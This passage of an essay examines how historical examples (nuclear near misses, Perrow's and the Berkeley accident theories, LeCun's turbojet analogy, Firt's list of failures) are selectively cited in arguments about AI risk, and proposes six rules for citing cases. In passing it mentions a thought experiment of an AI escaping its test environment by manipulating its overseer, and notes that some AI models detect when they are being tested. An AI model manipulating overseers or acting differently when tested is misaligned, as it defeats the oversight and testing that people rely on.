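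Before Thomas, Toby Crisford argued in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) that the simple method of counting past catastrophes is probably fine. But he thought there was a high chance he was missing something, because so many clever people accepted the idea of anthropic shadow.

Thomas admits that his analysis depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from their own existence. If the survivor assumes that she would exist on either kind of planet, she would compare only the planets where people survived. About 91% of the dangerous ones and 99% of the safer ones have had no eruption, so a clean record would favour the safer kind by only about 1.09 to 1. If every eruption killed everyone, both figures would be 100%, and a clean record would be no evidence. Thomas has the better argument, because a survivor knows that her planet survived and needs a good reason to ignore this.

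If he is right, failed prophecies do count as some evidence. Suppose that 20 preachers had each warned of a different doom, and that each doom really had a 50% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving all 20. Its survival is therefore strong evidence that the preachers were poor at predicting doom, even though nobody could have recorded a correct prophecy. The same reasoning applies to nuclear near misses. The fact that only survivors can tell those stories is a weak reason to think the danger was greater than the record suggests, even for a war that would have killed everyone.

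None of this is very reassuring about AI, because the relevant record is so short. Thomas discusses an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, based on how long humans have survived natural dangers. Surviving for 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. But weapons that might be able to kill everyone have existed only since the middle of the twentieth century. Even if the risk from them had been 1% a year since 1945, humanity would have had about a 44% chance of surviving until now. There is no record at all for superhuman AI. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history is generally a poor source of information about man-made dangers. Pessimists can fairly say that the record is too short to show that the risk is low, but it doesn't show that the risk is high either.

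### What false alarms cost

The expected-cost rule depends on a good estimate of the harm that acting would do, and responses to false alarms can do harm. The withdrawal of Bendectin probably put more pregnant women in hospital, and the swine flu vaccine paralysed some of the people it was meant to protect. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues from such effects against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms before anyone has shown that they are likely. He considers it incoherent because "precautionary steps create dangers of their own". In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he called the strongest version "literally paralyzing", since it forbids strict regulation, inaction and everything in between.

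Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that forbids every risk, but the expected-cost rule can account for it. Suppose that running from Nesse's lion in the dark carries a 0.5% chance of a fall as harmful as the attack. This adds 50 calories to the expected cost of running and raises the threshold from 1% to 1.5%. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that a precaution can be worth its cost even when harm is fairly unlikely. America Magazine reports that his proposals include an "anti-catastrophe principle", which would reserve precaution for pollution that might be catastrophic. His position therefore allows precautions against AI, as long as someone counts their costs.

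The decision is harder when a precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe. Suppose delaying advanced AI would remove a 5% chance of extinction, but would also leave humanity without a medical technology that could have removed a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic. Both risks are of extinction, so only their probabilities matter. On these invented numbers, delay is the better choice, but it would be the worse one if the probabilities were reversed. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan to build superhuman AI as a defence against nanotechnology is a real example of a precaution that could itself have led to a catastrophe. A list of disasters that technology caused omits the disasters it prevented, so it covers only one side of the comparison.

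### Why people remember disasters

Readers may already give disasters extra weight before they see anyone's list. In 1978 the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and four colleagues published experiments in which they asked people to judge how often Americans died of 41 causes. People thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed more than 15 times as many. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones that usually kill one person at a time.

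The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Part of the pattern occurs simply because people who are unsure tend to guess somewhere in the middle, so they overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. But this alone would not make them rank tornadoes above asthma as a cause of death.

A quiet success is even harder to remember than a death from asthma, because it has no victim. Readers therefore already tend to overestimate how common disasters are compared with successes, and a writer who gives disasters extra space because they deserve more weight is likely to make that error worse.

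Bostrom worries about the opposite error, that people may find it hard to take existential risks seriously enough because they have never witnessed an existential disaster. The two concerns are compatible, since people can exaggerate dangers they remember and neglect dangers that have never occurred. But if Bostrom is right, citing Chernobyl may not correct this neglect. It may only make readers more afraid of similar accidents, which are not the kind of danger he thinks they neglect.

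In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein described how such errors can spread through a society in what they called an availability cascade. People find a danger more plausible because others are talking about it, and when they repeat it, it seems more plausible still. Some go along with the alarm because they don't want to look callous or ignorant. Campaigners who understand this can start a cascade deliberately. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. After a television report in 1989 linked it to cancer in children, many Americans stopped buying apples, although government scientists thought the risk was much smaller than campaigners had said.

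A cascade can also spread a true warning, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good. But people can mistake repetition for independent evidence, as readers may when several writers retell the story of Fermi's "remote possibility". Reassurance can spread in the same way, as it probably did among bankers and rating agencies before 2008.

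## One standard for both camps

Optimists also have favourite historical examples. In June 2023, at the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. He added that Socrates opposed writing because people would lose their memories, that the Catholic Church feared the printing press would make it lose control of doctrine, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe.

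In the same month, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a "moral panic". He noted that fire can burn down cities but also kept people warm and made civilisation possible. He granted that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, but did not list them. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted such an outcome and, if so, why they were missing from the Pessimists Archive, which Andreessen cites.

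*AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, the LessWrong essay that objects to both lists, first sets out the argument that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, so they probably overestimate the risks of AI. It then objects that every technology on the lists turned out to be safe, so the lists show only that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. Nobody can apply that to AI without first knowing that AI is safe. The essay's author, who leans towards the pessimists, added in a reply to a comment that one could equally well argue that AI will probably be unsafe because some technologies, such as airships, proved unsafe and impossible to fix by trial and error.

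A more charitable reading of Andreessen's list is that people panic about every important technology, so panic about AI is no evidence of danger. That reasoning is valid, but it leaves open how dangerous AI is, and its premise is false. Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and serious alarm about them didn't begin until 1974. A collection of old newspaper alarms can't show that people panic about every important technology, because it leaves out the ones that alarmed nobody.

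One of LeCun's examples, the Church's fear of the printing press, belongs on the pessimists' list. Within seventy years of Gutenberg's Bible, Martin Luther's followers were using printed pamphlets to break with Rome, so the Church was right to fear for its control of doctrine. LeCun has himself said that the press led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, though he thinks its benefits were greater. He is probably right, which makes the Church's fear a true warning about a technology worth having. LeCun also says that the Ottoman Empire banned printing, but *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), by the historian Kathryn Schwartz, found little evidence for such a ban. LeCun used both examples again at a Paris technology fair in 2026, where, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that anyone who would block AI models as too dangerous was being "a medieval obscurantist".

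### Coffee and Rutherford

Scott Alexander discussed this kind of argument in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after reading an online argument that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it proved safe. He tried to find a sensible version of the argument and failed. One version is that most technologies turn out well, but people who argue this way also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Another is that prophecies of the end of the world always fail, but the warnings about overpopulation and global cooling were of mass death, not the end of the world, and some warnings of mass death have come true.

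Alexander then noticed that an argument he liked had the same form. His hostile paraphrase of Russell's story about Rutherford was that people wrongly called nuclear reactions impossible, so they might also be wrong to call superintelligent AI impossible. This argument refutes only someone who is completely certain that superintelligent AI is impossible, and few people are. He added that a single case need not make anyone less confident, since you can be very confident that you won't win the lottery even though somebody does.

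Alexander is a little hard on Russell here. "Experts might be wrong about AI" is a much weaker conclusion than "AI will be safe", so it needs much less support. The lottery comparison also depends on knowing that nearly all tickets lose, and nobody has a similar figure for how often experts are wrong when they call a technology impossible.

His more useful point is that the weight of an example depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose someone says that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred aspects of war matter as much as tanks, the weaker army will still be better at some of them. A person who went looking for Russian advantages was almost certain to find one, so the tanks should hardly change anyone's mind. If the person came across the fact by chance, a listener should become slightly more confident in a Russian victory. The coffee example would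 likewise count for a little if it came from an unbiased survey of old fears. This is the problem of filtered evidence again, but Alexander also applies it to an example from his own side and asks readers to tell him when he argues like the coffee thread.

### Two theories of accidents

Sociologists had a similar dispute about dangerous technologies decades earlier, and both camps chose their cases by outcome. Charles Perrow developed his theory in response to the Three Mile Island accident and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). As Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), he held that two features make a system prone to accidents. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone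 can correct it.

Perrow concluded that systems with both features will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and that people should not build them if an accident would be catastrophic. He thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

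Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that rarely fail. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) granted that experience seemed to support Perrow's view, but pointed to a few organisations that appeared to succeed anyway. Their examples were air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and flight operations on navy aircraft carriers. Bourrier (2011) writes in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* that the researchers deliberately decided "upfront" which organisations were reliable, and never meant to find out by studying a large sample.

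*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the traits researchers thought these organisations shared. Their leaders put safety first, they had backup systems, and they trained constantly. They also learned from near misses and gave people close to a danger the authority to act.

Neither set of cases could settle the matter, because each left out the opposite outcome. Dulac and colleagues add that the Berkeley cases were not exceptions to Perrow's theory. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

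The two camps also used different kinds of evidence. Perrow relied on documents written after accidents, while the Berkeley group spent much of its time watching people at work. Bourrier reports that Perrow accused the group of getting too close to its subjects to stay objective. Perrow's own sources had the opposite weakness, since accident investigators look for what went wrong.

The political scientist Scott Sagan used a better method in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested both theories on one record, the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, and labelled the Berkeley theory "optimistic" and Perrow's "pessimistic". There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which at first seemed to favour the optimists. Sagan worked out what each theory predicted, then searched the archives for near misses.

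He found many. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal to take off, and pilots began taxiing nuclear-armed interceptors towards the runway. An officer drove a car out and flashed its lights to stop them.

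In another case, the air force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup, so that headquarters could tell an attack on the radar from a broken connection. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed on the ice nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Sagan points out that if one of the bombs had exploded near the radar, the backup itself would have produced what looked like an attack.

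Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes Perrow as saying that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals.

Using one record for both theories stopped each camp from bringing its own cases, but it did not settle how to score the cases in that record. The alarm at Volk Field was a failure because a false signal nearly put nuclear-armed aircraft in the air during a crisis, and a success because a man on the spot had the sense and the freedom to stop them, as the Berkeley theory recommends. Both camps can claim a near miss unless they agree beforehand how to score it. *High reliability organizations* suggests that one could rate organisations on their safety habits before a serious failure. Comparing those ratings with later accidents would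 be a fairer test than either camp's original cases.

### Six rules for citing a case

These disputes and some older advice on using history suggest six rules for anyone who cites a past case in an argument about AI.

1. Say whether the example shows that something can happen, how it happens or how often. Aird drew this distinction when he checked the stories about Rutherford, Fermi and Wright.
2. Say how you found it. This rule comes from Alexander and, before him, from Yudkowsky's essay on filtered evidence.
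3. Give the denominator. Geddes (1990) shows what can happen without one. Scholars had noticed that fast-growing countries such as Taiwan and South Korea repressed their trade unions, and inferred that repression helped growth. She looked at developing countries in general and found almost no relationship, because many slow-growing ones repressed their unions too.
4. Cite the nearest contrary case, which is usually the one an informed opponent would mention first. Jacobs's notes on Andreessen ask for this.
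5. Decide beforehand what would count against you. Andreessen asks the pessimists, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" Richard Neustadt, co-author of the swine flu study, and Ernest May recommend a similar question in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They took it from Russell Alexander, the vaccine adviser who asked his colleagues in 1976 what new facts would change their minds.
6. List the likenesses and the differences. Neustadt and May advise officials to write down both before they argue from a precedent. The philosopher Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), explains which ones matter. The writer must say what connected the shared features to the outcome in the old case, and why the same connection should hold in the new one.

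A comparison in Hatz's review shows how to apply the sixth rule. Sastry and colleagues compare advanced computer chips to uranium because both are physical inputs that governments might control. They also note that inspectors cannot detect chips by their radiation, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent of releasing a trained model's weights, the numbers that let other people run it. The first difference makes control harder, and the second could defeat it. They therefore borrow the idea of controlling inputs without assuming that nuclear safeguards would work for chips.

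An existence claim can usually get by with the first rule and perhaps the last. A claim about frequency needs all six.

### Chernobyl, submarines and baby formula

In Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* (2023), Erez Firt, who manages a centre for humanities and AI in Haifa, replied to LeCun's case in the Munk Debate. LeCun had said of future AI systems, "If they are not safe, we won't build them in the first place." Firt answered that people have always tried to build things safely and have still failed. His examples were Chernobyl and "submarines that sink and baby formulas causing death and severe illness". He concluded that it is wise to start preparing because the risk from AI is high. His argument is a short version of the one pessimists often make, though he does not predict a catastrophe.

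A single counterexample is enough to refute what LeCun said, and Chernobyl is one. The examples provide much less support for Firt's view that the risk from AI is high. He does not say how he found them, but all three ended badly, which is presumably why he thought of them. His article appeared a month after the Titan submersible imploded with five people aboard. The baby formula may be the one that the Israeli company Remedia sold in 2003, which killed several infants because its German manufacturer had put too little vitamin B1 in it. Or he may mean the Chinese formula of 2008, made with milk that suppliers had adulterated with melamine. The difference matters because the Chinese formula was the result of fraud, not a failed attempt to make a safe product like Remedia's.

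American submarines are the closest counterexample. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men, the navy began a programme called SUBSAFE, which requires documented proof that the parts keeping water out of the hull meet their specifications. It has lost one submarine since then, compared with the roughly 21 it would have lost at the old rate. That submarine, the Scorpion, was lost in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification.

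SUBSAFE would have helped Firt's argument for preparation, because it shows how well preparation can work. The company that ran the Titan had refused to have the submersible independently certified. Together, the two cases make a better argument than a list of sinkings. An optimist could still point out that the navy started the programme only after a disaster and that this was soon enough.

Firt also needs to say what counts as a failure. If one fatal accident is enough, engineers have failed with trains, lifts and aeroplanes too, and the word "failure" no longer separates dangerous technologies from safe ones.

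Firt's historical examples give his argument only limited support. The makers of the Chernobyl reactor and of Remedia's formula trusted products that had serious faults, and AI companies could make the same mistake. But unlike the AI catastrophe Firt fears, both disasters left people who could study what had gone wrong. His concern actually rests on thought experiments, such as one in which an AI escapes its test environment by manipulating its overseer. An optimist should answer those, because discrediting the historical examples would not refute them.

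### Turbojets

Before the debate, LeCun told The Hub (2023) that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said that asking now how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. Engineers later put enormous resources into making jet engines reliable, and people now fly with complete peace of mind. He expects AI to become safe in the same way.

He claims that long engineering work can make a dangerous machine safe, and then makes a forecast about AI. The first claim is true, and he could have supported it with a failure rate. Regulators will let a twin-engined airliner fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport only if engines of its type stop in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, one of the two engines will stop on about one ten-hour flight in 2,500. The chance that the other stops within the next three hours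 is about one in 17,000. If the failures are independent, an airliner will lose both engines in this way on about one flight in 40 million. Birds or bad fuel can stop both at once, so the true risk is higher, but it is still very small.

These figures describe a technology that LeCun picked because engineers had made it safe. In 1930, the year he mentions, Frank Whittle applied for a patent on the turbojet. That October, the British airship R101 crashed in France on its first long voyage, killing 48 people. Engineers worked hard on airships too, but passenger services ended after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Airships are the closest counterexample, since anyone in 1930 who expected engineering to make both jets and airships safe would have been wrong about airships.

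LeCun himself gives two contrary cases, saying that people abandoned nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, because they were too dangerous. Carmakers had little to abandon, since they never got beyond models of nuclear cars. Orion ended soon after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which suggests that governments sometimes have to stop a dangerous project by law. LeCun relies more on engineers and customers, saying that if machines are dangerous, "people will not want them".

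That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement in the interview that current language models are "intrinsically unsafe", because people have kept using them in enormous numbers. He could answer that they are too limited to threaten humanity, so users have little to fear. But then their popularity is not evidence of what customers would do if a more dangerous system were just as useful.

He did make one forecast that others can score, betting that systems that are easier to control would replace these models within five years, by June 2028. At the end of 2026, the leading companies still depend on these models. He named no test for the claim that people will not build unsafe AI. He would need to say what laboratory result should persuade a company to stop.

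LeCun is less careful when he judges other people's forecasts. In Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he notes that for seventy years researchers have repeatedly and wrongly predicted human-level AI within about ten years. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when it will arrive. But people may also make many premature forecasts about a technology that does eventually arrive, so the failed forecasts alone cannot show that human-level AI is still far away.

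Bartha's rule is the hardest one for the turbojet comparison to meet. Jet engines became safe because engineers could run them to destruction on a test stand and examine the pieces, and because an airliner can lose an engine and still land. LeCun expects something similar for AI. He says developers will begin with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox and switch them off if necessary. If that works, the turbojet is a good precedent. But some AI models can detect that they are being tested, which a jet engine or a drug cannot do, and nobody knows whether developers could safely test a superhuman AI until it fails.

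### Objections to the standard

Alexander thinks it would be nearly impossible to show whether groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and that requiring such proof "would eliminate 90%+ of discourse". Each speaker in the Munk Debate had six minutes for an opening statement, too little time to survey every technology.

But a careful version can be short. Firt could have written, "Engineers do sometimes build unsafe things, as at Chernobyl. I chose that case because it went wrong, and most reactors have not." LeCun could have said, "Engineers made jet engines safe but never managed it with airships. I think AI is more like the jet engine because we can test it in small steps." Each version takes a few seconds to say and drops only the suggestion that the example is typical. Speakers can also offer one piece of evidence at a time, as Alexander accepts, provided they ask listeners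 to change their minds only a little.

A second objection is that holding both camps to the same rules would create a false balance, but the rules do not require every disaster to be paired with a success. An honest account of nuclear power would include Chernobyl and thousands of uneventful reactor-years, while one of banking would include many crises. Sagan tested two theories on the same record and reported that one did better, which is a fair result even though it disappointed one side.

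The amount of evidence each camp needs depends on how strong its claim is. Someone who says a catastrophe is possible needs less evidence than someone who says it is nearly certain. An optimist who calls it practically impossible needs as much as the most confident pessimist.

The most serious objection is to the third rule, because people can disagree about the denominator. Roberts, of the Berkeley group, proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any organisation would pass, since most hazardous activities could go wrong at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant could have a disaster every day and still count as highly reliable. They prefer to count accidents for a given activity over a common period. They say landings on aircraft carriers have a relatively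 high accident rate by that measure, although carriers were one of the Berkeley group's main examples.

The space shuttle shows how much the choice of unit can matter when measuring safety. Two of its 135 flights ended in disaster, or about one in 68, which would be intolerable for an airline. But the shuttles travelled about 870 million kilometres, so they had one fatal accident per 435 million kilometres. American road vehicles have a fatal crash about every 140 million kilometres, so the shuttle was about three times as safe as a car when measured by distance.

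Measuring the space shuttle's risk per kilometre is absurd, because both lost shuttles broke up during launch or re-entry, and circling the Earth for another week added millions of kilometres at little extra risk. The unit should match the source of the danger, so flights are a better denominator than kilometres. For AI, the right unit depends on whether the danger comes mainly from training a new model or from using it, and people disagree about that too. A writer can at least give the rate in both units and say whether the conclusion changes.
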